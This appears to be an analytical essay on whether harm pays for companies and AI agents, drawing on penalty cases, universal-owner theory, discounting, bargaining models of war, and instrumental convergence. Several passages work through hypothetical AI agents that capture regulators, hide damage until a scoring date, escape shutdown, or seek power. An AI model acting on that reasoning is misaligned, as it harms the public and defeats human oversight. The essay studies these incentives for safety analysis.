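If the executives had foreseen only the penalties most closely tied to the West Virginia plant, the result would hardly change. If they had foreseen all the penalties and thought the incinerator could prevent them, polluting would have needed much better odds to be worthwhile. Even 8% is slightly above the 6% from the four even chances, but both figures are too imprecise to settle the matter. Shapira and Zingales doubt that later costs will change their conclusion, because the payments come so late and DuPont has separated itself from the business.

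The companies still benefit from delay. They can pay North Carolina's $455 million over 15 years, which makes it worth only about $355 million today, according to ChemXplore's *DuPont, Chemours and Corteva settle PFAS claims tied to Fayetteville Works*.

The earlier penalties also failed to end the pollution. In August 2025, a federal judge ordered Chemours to stop releasing unlawful amounts of chemicals from the same West Virginia plant. An environmental group had complained that the company had exceeded its permit limits for more than five years, as Fortune (2026) reported.

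### When a company cannot pay

A penalty deters a company only up to the amount the company can lose. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because it could never pay more than $100 million.

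The same limit discourages spending on safety. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage, and $1.5 million of equipment would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The equipment prevents $10 million of damage on average, so it is well worth buying. The company's own saving depends on its wealth and the law:

| Company | Expected saving from the equipment | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay the full $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |
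| Has $100 million and is liable for any accident | $1 million | No |
| Has $100 million and is liable only if it was careless | $2 million | Yes |

In the last case, buying the equipment frees the company from all liability, not just half the risk. Shavell therefore found the problem less serious when courts punish only carelessness. That rule works only if a court can tell what reasonable care would have been, which is hard when the company has hidden the danger.

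A company that can't afford the damage it could cause has little reason to buy insurance that would cover it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. In Shavell's model, anyone in this position who cares only about average gains and losses buys no insurance. An AI told to maximize expected profit would also buy none unless the law required it.

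Limited liability also protects shareholders. If a company can't pay its debts, they lose the value of their shares but don't normally have to pay the rest. And they can take money out of the company before the victims make their claims.

Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin, is a well-known recent example. In 2007, a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misleading people about the drug's risk of addiction. According to the US Supreme Court, members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, withdrew about $11 billion over the next decade, roughly three quarters of the company's assets. Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and in 2020 it pleaded guilty to further federal crimes and accepted penalties of $8.3 billion, far more than it could pay. The government agreed to collect only $225 million directly, which left more for states, towns and other creditors.

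The Sacklers, who owned Purdue, did not keep all the money they took out of the company. Creditors can ask a court to reverse payments that owners took to avoid debts, which gave the states some bargaining power. An earlier plan would have protected the Sacklers from further lawsuits in return for up to $6 billion, but the Supreme Court rejected it in 2024 because it bound victims who had not agreed. In November 2025, a bankruptcy judge approved a new plan under which the family pays up to $6.5 billion over 15 years and Purdue pays about $900 million. Victims who reject the deal can still sue the family, whose members have denied wrongdoing.

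Under the schedule state officials announced, $2.9 billion of the family's money is due within three years. If the rest comes in equal yearly payments, the full $6.5 billion is worth about $5.1 billion today at an interest rate of 5%. The family's lawyers have said more than half of the money withdrawn went to taxes or to businesses the family would sell to fund a settlement. The deal might therefore take most of what the family kept from that decade, but not necessarily what it had earned earlier or has since made by investing the money.

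DuPont's reorganization has protected it less than a bankruptcy might have. In 2024, a court ruled that if the old DuPont is liable in North Carolina, so are the new DuPont and Corteva, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Court Grants Significant Win in Attorney General Stein's PFAS Case Against Chemours* (2024). Chemours pays half of the state's 2026 settlement, and the other two companies split the rest, as Claims Journal's *Chemours, DuPont, Corteva Settle North Carolina 'Forever Chemicals' Claims for $455M* (2026) reported. DuPont and Corteva must also provide a $135 million reserve in case Chemours can no longer pay for its clean-up work. The reserve would keep clean water flowing to families with polluted wells, according to the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality's *Attorney General Jackson, DEQ Secretary Wilson announce nearly $600M deal with DuPont/Chemours*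 (2026).

### Customers, investors and strangers

A company can also lose business when people learn what it has done. How much it loses seems to depend on who the victims were.

The economist Jonathan Karpoff and various co-authors have measured this loss using share prices. They take the fall in a company's value when the news comes out and subtract the expected legal penalties. In cases of false accounts, they also subtract the amount by which the false figures had inflated the share price. The remainder is an estimate of the reputational loss, the profits that investors expect the company to lose because others will trust it less.

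Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misleading investors. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large. Karpoff and Lott (1993) also found that reputational losses made up most of the cost to companies accused of fraud, including fraud against customers.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies accused of breaking environmental laws lost only about as much value as the legal penalties would explain. John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo studied British financial companies and found that reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when a company had harmed its customers or investors, but that there was no such loss when it had harmed other people.

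This difference makes sense if people punish a company mainly to protect themselves. A customer who buys a faulty product expects the next one to be faulty too. But someone who buys a Teflon pan in Chicago loses nothing when the factory pollutes a well in West Virginia. Shareholders may even approve if the pollution raises profits, unless they also own businesses it harms.

These estimates depend on separating legal from reputational losses, which is difficult when a company still faces lawsuits. The pollution cases also date from 1980 to 2000, and customers may care more about pollution now. But the results support Shapira and Zingales's decision to leave reputation out of their 19% calculation. They also suggest that an AI that counted only profit would have more reason to be honest with its customers than to avoid poisoning people who don't buy from it.

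### The companies nobody caught

DuPont and Purdue are famous because people exposed the harm they caused, so they are not a representative sample of harmful companies. They make harm look less profitable than it is, because companies that escape detection pay no fines or settlements. They may also make serious harm look more common than it is, because a company that buys an incinerator to destroy its waste rarely makes the news. These cases show that causing harm can be profitable, but we can't use them to estimate how often it is.

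Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud goes undetected. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine their accounts closely. More fraud came to light at these companies than at others. From this difference, the researchers estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. If the new auditors also missed some, the true share is lower.

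Even a one-in-three chance of detection may make accounting fraud a bad bet for long-term owners. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that for every dollar by which fraud had inflated its value, a company lost that dollar and another $3.08 when the fraud was discovered. If owners keep the extra dollar when fraud goes undetected, fraud pays only when the chance of detection is below about 25%. A manager who plans to sell shares before the fraud is discovered may still expect to profit.

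Pollution seems harder to detect than fraud, although the evidence is rougher. In 1991, the EPA let chemical companies report risks they had withheld without facing the full penalties. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, which suggests they had reported only about a fifth of the total on time. Some of the late reports may have been trivial, since a cautious company would have reported anything that might cause trouble later. But other risks stayed secret, and a decade later regulators still knew almost nothing about the chemical C8.

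## Whether owning the whole economy makes an investor careful

A shareholder who owns shares only in a polluting company gains if the damage falls on somebody else's business. A universal owner, an investor that holds a slice of nearly the whole economy, probably owns part of that other business too. Large pension funds and index funds come close to this. Some investors and legal scholars therefore expect these funds to stop harm that a company's other shareholders would welcome.

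### One polluter and everyone else's shares

Suppose all listed companies together are worth $1 billion. One of them, a chemical company worth $100 million, could add $10 million to its value by dumping waste in a river. Fisheries, farms and water companies downstream, all of them listed, would lose $30 million of theirs. The effect on two investors with $10 million each is very different:

| Investor | Chemical company | Other companies | Total |
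|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 10% of the chemical company and nothing else | +$1m | $0 | **+$1m** |
| Owns 1% of every company | +$0.1m | −$0.3m | **−$0.2m** |

The universal owner would prefer the chemical company to treat its waste, even though the owner's shares in that company would then be worth less. But a larger stake in the polluter can reverse that preference. If the waste went untreated, an investor with 4% of the chemical company and 1% of everything else would gain $400,000 on the polluter and lose $300,000 on the other companies.

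In *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon bases a legal theory on the risks that diversification cannot remove. A fire at one company hardly matters to someone who owns shares in thousands, but climate change, a financial crisis or serious social unrest can lower the value of most of them at once. Gordon argues that managers of broad funds should use their votes and influence mainly to reduce these risks.

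The usual example is climate change. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, imagines that BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and that shares in both companies fall by 20%, which loses BlackRock's portfolios $6.3 billion. Condon then uses an economic model of the climate to estimate the damage the portfolios avoid over the next century. Discounted at 7% a year, that damage comes to $9.7 billion, so the portfolios gain $3.4 billion overall.

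Condon calls this an oversimplification, and it leaves out how the oil market would respond. If other producers pumped more oil, their emissions would replace some of those avoided. If more than about 35% were replaced, BlackRock's portfolios would lose money overall, ignoring any profit on its shares in those producers.

### Why the owner's interest may not reach the company

BlackRock mostly invests other people's money for a small yearly fee. If the fee were 0.1% of assets, a $3.4 billion gain for clients would bring BlackRock an extra $3.4 million a year. That is very little for a firm that manages more than $15 trillion (Bernd 2026, *How BlackRock Became Texas’ Comeback Kid*). Rival index funds own the same companies, so their clients would gain too, and BlackRock would not attract new customers by producing the gain.

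The law is another obstacle, because directors must act in the interest of their own company. Chevron's directors could not openly give up a fifth of its value to protect other companies' property. Shareholders have more freedom, because they have no legal duty to vote for what is best for the company. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argue that a focus on the single firm is still the norm in corporate law. Gordon (2023), a reply also titled *Systematic Stewardship*, argues that law and practice have already moved beyond this, and that companies have long had both diversified and undiversified owners, whose interests differ.

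Those differences can exist inside one fund manager. BlackRock runs broad funds, which might gain from Condon's plan, and energy funds, which would lose. It owes a duty to the clients of both. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, Tallarita (2023) considers this a serious conflict. Condon points out that a pension fund avoids it if it pays all its members from one portfolio.

Many polluters also have an owner who can ignore the index funds. Tallarita examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a broad world index. Insiders own more than 5% of the shares in two thirds of these companies. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, insiders own more than 20% of the shares in 94% of them. Index funds have even less influence over companies with no listed shares.

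### Climate votes and the retreat from climate alliances

Some evidence suggests that large diversified owners have reduced emissions. José Azar, Miguel Duro, Igor Kadach and Gaizka Ormazabal studied the "Big Three" index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. These managers focused their efforts on large emitters, and companies in which they held more shares tended to emit less carbon dioxide afterwards. This may not mean less pollution overall, since a company can lower its own emissions by selling a coal plant.

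Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found a similar link between mutual fund ownership and lower emissions among listed US companies. But they found that independent private companies, which usually have only a few owners, were less likely to pollute than listed ones. If diversified ownership were the main restraint on pollution, the private companies should have polluted more.

Investor pressure peaked in 2021, when asset managers backed an average of 63% of climate-related shareholder proposals, according to *As climate risks skyrocket largest asset managers vote for more climate related* by Climate Action 100+, an investor alliance that presses large emitters to change. In May 2021, a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1 won three seats on Exxon's board. Prentice and Kerber (2026) report in *US SEC will not pursue charges against climate group* that the Big Three had backed some of its candidates.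 Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon itself needed to focus on the energy transition, so an investor who cared only about Exxon's profits could have voted the same way.

The largest managers then withdrew:

- Vanguard left the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, whose members had promised to work towards net-zero emissions by 2050, in 2022.
- In early 2024, State Street left Climate Action 100+ and BlackRock largely stepped back from it, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*.
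- In January 2025, BlackRock left the Net Zero initiative, which suspended its activities within days. The six largest US banks had just left a similar alliance, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero* (2025) describes.
- In February 2026, the initiative restarted without the 2050 goal, ESG Dive reported. It had just over 250 members, down from about 330. Manifest counts none of the world's nine largest managers among them, although ESG Dive lists State Street's European branches.

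By its own count, BlackRock supported 47% of environmental and social proposals in the year to June 2021 and about 4% in the year to June 2024. It said many of the later proposals were too prescriptive or would not have benefited shareholders.

BlackRock also said that leaving the Net Zero initiative would not change how it managed clients' portfolios, according to Fortune's *BlackRock leaves climate group amid Wall Street exodus* (2025). If so, joining had probably changed little either. Ceres, which campaigns for investors to manage climate risk, reports in *North American investors are forging ahead on climate action, just more quietly* that most large institutional investors in the region still try to do so. But a fund can manage its own risk without making a polluter stop.

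Political pressure probably explains much of the retreat. Texas blacklisted BlackRock over its environmental policies until 2025. Bernd reports that the firm has since won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and gas plants. In October 2026, the SEC decided not to charge the Big Three over the Exxon vote, but said that investors who join a group campaigning to replace directors could lose the right to use a short disclosure form. All three managers depend on that form because they own more than 5% of so many companies. An expected penalty normally discourages harm in the payoff test, but this one discouraged investors from trying to prevent harm.

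In August 2026, a Dutch pension fund moved nearly half a billion euros away from BlackRock, a decision that *Dutch Pension Fund Pulls Nearly Half a Billion Euros* (Common Dreams, 2026) linked to BlackRock's fossil fuel investments. The sum was tiny compared with the $15 trillion BlackRock manages, so it gave the company little financial reason to change course.

### People who own few shares

Even a universal owner with complete control over every company would tolerate some very harmful acts. Suppose the waste in the earlier example still does $30 million of damage, but only $5 million of it falls on listed companies. The rest falls on residents' health and small family farms.

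| Who bears the $30 million of damage | Change in the value of all listed companies | Net effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies only | −$20m | −$20m |
| Listed companies $5m, other people $25m | +$5m | −$20m |

The dumping is equally bad for society in both cases, but in the second it makes the universal owner richer. DuPont's pollution was closer to the second case, because it mainly harmed the health of people near the plant.

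Wages raise the same problem. If every company cut its workers' pay and the workers had nowhere better to go, profits would rise by the amount of the cut, minus whatever the companies lost because workers had less to spend. The owner of all the companies could gain from this while most people became poorer.

Tallarita shows that large funds cover the world economy unevenly. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its output. Companies held by BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) get only 8% of their revenues there. Small farmers grow 90% of several important crops in Nigeria, and a drought that ruins them may not affect any share index.

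Large companies can also protect themselves without helping anyone else, for example by moving their offices away from a coast that floods. For American funds, the size of the losses from climate change is also uncertain. Tallarita cites three estimates of the US share of worldwide climate damage, which range from 0.6% to 15%. An index fund manager who believed the lowest figure would have much less reason to spend money on preventing climate change, although damage abroad could still hurt US companies that earn money there.

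### Air fares and coal

Investors who own shares in competing companies, which is known as common ownership, can have a reason to want higher prices. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, there is a more than 90% chance that two competing US companies share an investor who owns at least 5% of each.

Suppose an airline could earn another $5 million by cutting its fares, which would cost its only rival $8 million and leave passengers $6 million better off. An investor who owns only the first airline would want the cut, but one who owns 5% of each airline would lose $150,000 from it. The rival's loss comes from ordinary competition, which benefits customers, yet under the universal-owner argument it counts as damage to avoid.

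José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) looked for this effect on US air routes. For each route, they combined the airlines' market shares with a measure of how far the investors who controlled one airline also owned its rivals. Fares tended to rise with this combined measure. They estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners for each airline.

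Fares and common ownership might rise together for other reasons, so the researchers also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, another large fund manager. The deal increased common ownership more on some routes than on others, for reasons that had little to do with air travel. Fares rose more on the routes where common ownership increased most.

Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone (2022) disputed the result. They found that the link with fares came from the market shares in the combined measure, not from who owned the airlines. An airline's market share and fares can both change when demand changes or a competitor leaves, even if its ownership stays the same. They also objected to how the earlier study treated airlines in bankruptcy, when shareholders have little control. Pauline Kennedy and colleagues estimated a model of airline competition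 and also found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

These criticisms seriously weaken the estimate of 3% to 7%, but do not remove the incentive. Investors might fail to act on it because they have little influence over fares, or because their managers gain little from higher profits. Tallarita also cites Florian Ederer and Bruno Pellegrino, who estimated that the growth of common ownership between 1994 and 2018 moved a large amount of welfare from consumers to companies. Their estimate depends on assuming that companies take their shareholders' other investments into account, which is the point in dispute.

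A lawsuit over coal directly links climate policy to higher prices. In 2024, Texas and ten other states accused the Big Three of using their shares in coal companies to cut production and raise prices. A federal judge let most of the case proceed in August 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc.* The judge found only that the alleged conduct, if it happened, could be illegal.

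The states pointed to the coal company Peabody, whose profit rose by 854% while its production fell by about a quarter. When prices rose, few coal companies seemed willing to risk producing more, because transport problems caused much of the rise, the rise did not last, and new mines take a long time to open (S&P Global, 2025). The managers' lawyers said that nobody had told coal companies to produce less and that coal output rose in the years covered by the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026).

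Burning less coal reduces climate damage, and a coal shortage also raises coal companies' profits. An investor who owned the whole market might want less coal produced for either reason, so a cut in production would not show which one mattered.

Vanguard denied acting unlawfully but agreed in February 2026 to pay $29.5 million. For five years, its US funds must vote only in their own investors' financial interests and must not press any company to cut carbon emissions. If climate change lowers the value of the whole market, a broad index fund may be unable to meet both requirements.

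### Three instructions for the same agent

An owner could tell an AI agent to raise the value of a broad index, raise the value of one company, or make that company's shares beat the index. The third instruction is a relative-performance objective, which measures only the difference between the agent's result and a benchmark.

Suppose the agent runs a company that makes up 20% of an index, and its rivals make up the rest. All of them ship goods through the same port, but the agent's company keeps larger inventories and would suffer less if the port closed.

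| Possible act | Agent's company | Each rival | Whole index | Agent's company minus index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve its own product | +5% | 0% | +1.0% | +4.0 points |
| Block rivals' deliveries | +10% | −5% | −2.0% | +12.0 points |
| Damage the port | −4% | −10% | −8.8% | +4.8 points |
| Improve the port | +6% | +8% | +7.6% | −1.6 points |

An agent told to raise the index would improve the port. An agent told to raise the value of its own company would block its rivals' deliveries, but it would never damage the port, because that would make the company poorer. An agent told to beat the index would also block the deliveries. If it could not block them, it would damage the port, even though every company would lose and it could have improved its own product instead.

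The arithmetic behind the last column is simple:

> lead over the index = (1 − company's share of the index) × (company's return − rivals' return)

The company's lead over its rivals grows by the same amount whether it adds one percentage point to its own return or takes one from theirs. A fund manager whose pay depends on beating the market has a similar incentive. In 2008, when the S&P 500 lost 37%, a fund that lost 30% beat it by seven points.

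Companies often set executives' pay by comparing the company's results with its rivals', partly to avoid rewarding an executive for a boom that lifted the whole industry. Condon cites research that found companies do this less when they share more owners with their rivals. An investor who owns all the competitors has little to gain when one beats another, although customers might benefit.

A fixed target, such as a return of 7% a year, would remove the agent's reason to damage the port, but the agent would still have a reason to block the rivals' deliveries, because doing so raises the company's own value by 10%.

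## When a long horizon discourages harm and when it encourages it

A patient agent gives more weight to lasting effects than an impatient one. Patience therefore discourages acts that bring a quick gain followed by years of losses, but encourages acts that bring a loss now followed by years of gains. The argument that an AI with a long horizon would protect the economy it depends on rests on the assumption that harm always brings a quick gain and lasting losses.

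### A quick gain and a lasting loss

Garett Jones's point that powerful countries mostly trade with weak ones rather than conquer them supports this argument well. Conquest is expensive, and the conqueror loses a trading partner that would have kept supplying goods every year. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* reports more generally that many social scientists think war is usually costlier, riskier and more wasteful than trade for rational, well-informed parties who can negotiate.

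Suppose an AI could seize $100 million worth of goods today, but doing so would ruin a trading partner and cost the AI $5 million a year in lost trade, starting next year. Whether the seizure is profitable depends on the AI's discount rate, which is the yearly return it requires for waiting. A rate of 5% corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.95.

At a discount rate r, a loss of c a year forever is worth c ÷ r today, because that sum invested at r would pay c every year. A one-off gain of G is therefore too small to justify the loss when G < c ÷ r, which means that

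> restraint pays when r < c ÷ G

With G = 100 and c = 5, the AI earns more by restraint at any discount rate below 5%. At 2%, the lost trade is worth $250 million today, far more than the seized goods. At 10%, it is worth only $50 million, so the AI earns more by seizing the goods.

The AI also has to expect to operate long enough to benefit from the trade. With a discount rate of 3%, it would leave its partner alone if it expected to operate forever. But if there were a 3% chance each year that its owner would replace it, its effective discount rate would rise to just over 6%, and the seizure would pay.

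Thompson argues that people could restrain even an AI with no long-term stake, because they can refuse to produce. If they keep little in stock, there is little for the AI to steal. To get more, it has to trade on credit for goods people have not made yet.

### A one-off cost and a lasting gain

Other harmful acts have the opposite timing. A company might sell below cost until its only rival goes bankrupt, then charge high prices for decades. It might also spend heavily to capture a regulator, meaning to win enough influence over the agency that it stops enforcing costly rules. If the act costs K today and brings in g a year from next year on, the gains are worth g ÷ r, so

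> harm pays when r < g ÷ K

The table compares the $100 million seizure with spending $100 million to capture a regulator, which saves the company $5 million a year:

| Discount rate | Value today of $5 million a year | Profit from the seizure | Profit from capturing the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $250m | −$150m | +$150m |
| 5% | $100m | $0 | $0 |
| 10% | $50m | +$50m | −$50m |

Making the agent more patient removes its reason to seize the goods but gives it a reason to capture the regulator. So an owner who knows only that an AI has a long horizon can't tell whether that makes it safer.

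By the same arithmetic, gains from trade don't guarantee that either party is safe from the other. The theorem of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. But *Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the theorem compares trading with leaving each other alone, so it does not rule out that one party could gain more by killing the other and taking its property. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories when their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

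Suppose trade with a small community earns an AI $10 million a year, and seizing the community's land would cost $50 million. If machines could earn $20 million a year from the land, seizing it would raise the AI's income by $10 million a year, which would pay at any discount rate below 20%. If the land would earn only $8 million a year without its people, seizing it would never pay, however patient the AI was. Jones's argument fits an economy like the second, where trading with people earns more than taking their land.

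### Fighting once to stop paying for arms

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, found that a longer future can make people fight more. In their model, two sides can share a prize in every period, but they cannot sign a binding agreement to disarm, so both must keep paying for arms. A fight destroys part of the prize once. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing. Fighting pays when

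> chance of another period > destruction ÷ (destruction + both sides' spending on arms)

They tested this on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The prize was 100 points, each player spent 30 points on arms, and a fight destroyed 30 points of the prize, so fighting had a higher expected payoff than settling when the chance of another round was above one third. Either player could start a fight alone. The instructions called settling "split" and fighting "flip" to avoid influencing the students.

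| Chance of another round | Expected points if both settle | Expected points from a fight | Choices to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

The students fought much more often when the game was likely to continue. The small rise in fighting as the odds of continuing went from 50% to 75% could be due to chance. Students also chose to fight more than a quarter of the time even when it clearly did not pay, so some may have been gambling or confused. The rules guaranteed that the loser would never recover, whereas countries that lose wars often rebuild. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to this incentive, but not how often real conflicts create it.

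Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) had already argued in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that such wars can happen without mistakes or irrationality, because a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage.

### An AI that people might switch off

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applies similar reasoning to an AI under human control. The AI earns one unit of reward in each period, but people may shut it down permanently, with the same probability p each time. It can instead pay a one-off cost to escape their control, and then earn its reward forever. If d is its discount factor, then

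> value of staying under control = 1 ÷ (1 − d × (1 − p))
>
> value of escaping = d ÷ (1 − d) − cost of escaping

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per period | Most the AI would pay to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 periods' reward |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 periods' reward |
| 0.5 | 50% | Nothing |

The most patient AI would give up by far the most to escape shutdown, although it faces the smallest risk of shutdown in any one period. The least patient AI would not try to escape even if it had to give up nothing but time, because the attempt would use up a period in which it could have earned a reward.

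In the model, escape always succeeds, which makes escaping look much more attractive than it would usually be. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the most patient AI in the table would need about a 51% chance of success to try an escape that didn't require giving up any reward, and about 61% if the attempt meant giving up ten periods' reward.

If people never shut the AI down, it has nothing to gain by escaping. But Saklakov also argues that if an AI would lose nothing by fighting, people who know this have reason to shut it down first, so peace is not stable. A regulator with the power to close a fund poses a similar threat to an AI that runs it.

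### Scoring dates and repeated dealings

Owners rarely give an agent a discount rate, but they choose when to measure its results. Suppose an owner will measure an AI's total profit on 31 December and then replace the AI. The $100 million seizure would count in full if it happened in December, but the trade lost afterward would not. This AI would also have no reason to capture the regulator, because the savings would arrive after 31 December.

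Scoring the AI on the market value of its portfolio makes its score reflect some losses that come after the scoring date. If the AI does lasting damage to a company it owns and investors notice, the share price falls at once, which lowers the AI's score even though most of the lost profits come later. This works only if investors can see the damage, so the AI would have a reason to hide it until after the scoring date.

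A scoring date also gives an agent a reason to push prices up for a single day. In 2002, Mark Carhart and three co-authors reported that some US mutual fund managers had bought more of the shares they already held just before the end of a quarter, which inflated the reported value of their funds.

Repeated dealings can restrain an agent when its partners can retaliate. Suppose a trader earns $10 million from each honest deal, or $30 million by cheating once, after which nobody will deal with it again. If it values all future deals equally, honesty earns more on average when the chance of another deal after each one is always above two thirds. At exactly two thirds, the trader can expect three honest deals in total, worth the same $30 million as cheating.

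Pedro Dal Bó (2005), whose experiment McBride and Skaperdas used as a model for their own, found that people cooperated more when further rounds were more likely. His subjects played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. The chances of another round were the same as in the experiment on conflict, where a longer future had the opposite effect. In Dal Bó's game, a player who was cheated could retaliate in the next round, while the loser of a fight in the conflict experiment could not.

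The threat of retaliation no longer deters cheating if everyone knows which deal will be the last. Suppose it is the tenth. Neither side then has future business to protect, so both expect cheating. That leaves nothing to protect in the ninth deal either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal. A fund that trades on an exchange faces even less retaliation, because the people it trades with usually do not know who it is.

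### Avoiding ruin, but only one's own

Some investors avoid extreme risks because of how they measure success. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule for placing repeated bets. The rule maximizes the average logarithm of wealth, which gives the fastest long-run growth. On this scale, doubling $50 million counts the same as doubling $100 million, and losing everything counts as an infinite loss.

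An investor can repeatedly make a bet that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. An investor who cares only about average wealth would stake everything each time, and would have a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. Under Kelly's rule, the investor would stake 20% of their wealth each time.

A fund that follows the rule will refuse any act that could wipe it out, but it may still accept a very dangerous one. Suppose it has $100 million and could provoke a crisis, with a 90% chance of gaining $40 million and a 10% chance of a punishment that takes $90 million. The average change in the logarithm of its wealth is

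> 0.9 × ln(1.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1) ≈ +0.07

This is positive, so the rule favours provoking the crisis. If the punishment took the full $100 million, the rule would forbid provoking it. The fund could get around this by keeping a few million dollars out of a court's reach, much as limited liability protects shareholders' other property. The calculation would be the same even if the crisis cost everyone else a trillion dollars.

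Fear of ruin can make an agent more dangerous. A fund with a 1% chance of closure each year has only a 37% chance of surviving a century. If the main threat is a regulator that could confiscate everything, a fund that strictly follows Kelly's rule would accept almost any loss it could survive to remove that threat.

### Why capable agents may still fight

Two sides may fail to reach a deal even when fighting would be worse for both. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein studies this problem using the bargaining model of war, which treats war as a wasteful way to divide something. Suppose two sides dispute $100 million, a war would destroy $20 million of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect $40 million from fighting, so both would prefer an equal split.

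Goldstein considers three ways that bargaining between people and AI systems of roughly human ability could fail. One is disagreement about who would win. If each side in the example believes it has a 70% chance of victory, each expects $56 million from a war, and no division of $100 million gives both that much. AI systems' abilities are hard to measure, and nobody has fought such a war, so disagreement is likely.

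Another danger is a shift in power. Suppose two sides share $100 million a year. A war would immediately reduce this to $80 million a year, all of it going to the winner. Each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect $40 million a year from fighting. But one side is growing stronger and will soon be able to hold the other to $20 million a year. It could offer the weakening side the whole $100 million this year, but it cannot credibly promise to be generous later. By fighting now, the weakening side gives up $60 million this year and expects $20 million a year more afterwards. War is therefore more profitable for the weakening side at any discount rate below 33%, so patience again makes conflict more likely.

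Goldstein's third concern is that humans and AI systems might be unable to agree on limits once a war between them began. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or treat prisoners well because both have cities and prisoners, but an AI may have neither. Goldstein suggests measuring AI systems' abilities better, capping how fast those abilities grow, and even giving AI systems territory so that the two sides have more in common.

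The model does not apply to an AI vastly more powerful than people, because such an AI would lose very little by fighting them. Goldstein compares such a fight to a person stepping on an anthill.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) distinguish two reasons that highly capable AI systems might fight. They call a conflict "costly" if everyone involved would have preferred some other outcome. They first claim that capability may not be enough to avoid such conflicts. An AI might understand that a deal would be better and still be unable to prove its strength or make a believable promise.

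They also argue that a conflict can be terrible for people without harming the AI systems that fight it very much. Suppose two AI-run funds sabotage each other's computers and cut off a city's electricity. If the funds lose almost nothing, they have little to gain from a truce, however much the city suffers. A relative-performance objective makes this worse. If each fund's score is its lead over the other, anything that raises one score lowers the other by the same amount, so no truce could improve both scores.

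### Whether most goals make power useful

In the scenarios so far, an agent has something specific to gain from harm. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued much more broadly that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to survive, keep its goal, improve itself and acquire resources, because these would help it achieve that goal. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. Even an AI that only calculated digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers, and people might get in its way.

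In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. An AI whose only goal was to fetch a carton of milk quickly would be slower if it stopped to gather resources first.

To test the broader claim, Gallow imagines an AI with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices would be rational for it more often than chance. The AI tends towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve its current desires, and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek resources or survival, and concludes that the results support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

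Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power-seeking is a matter of degree. Most people want some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world. Predictions of catastrophe depend on AI systems seeking so much power that people permanently lose control, and Thorstad argues that neither informal arguments nor mathematical theorems have shown that they will.

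The best-known theorems come from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). In a simplified example, an AI can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room and settle permanently in any of three other states. If we assign four different rewards to the four states at random, the highest reward is in the room three times out of four. Staying switched on is therefore better for most possible goals. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that agents who care about the future almost as much as the present would tend to gather resources at others' expense.

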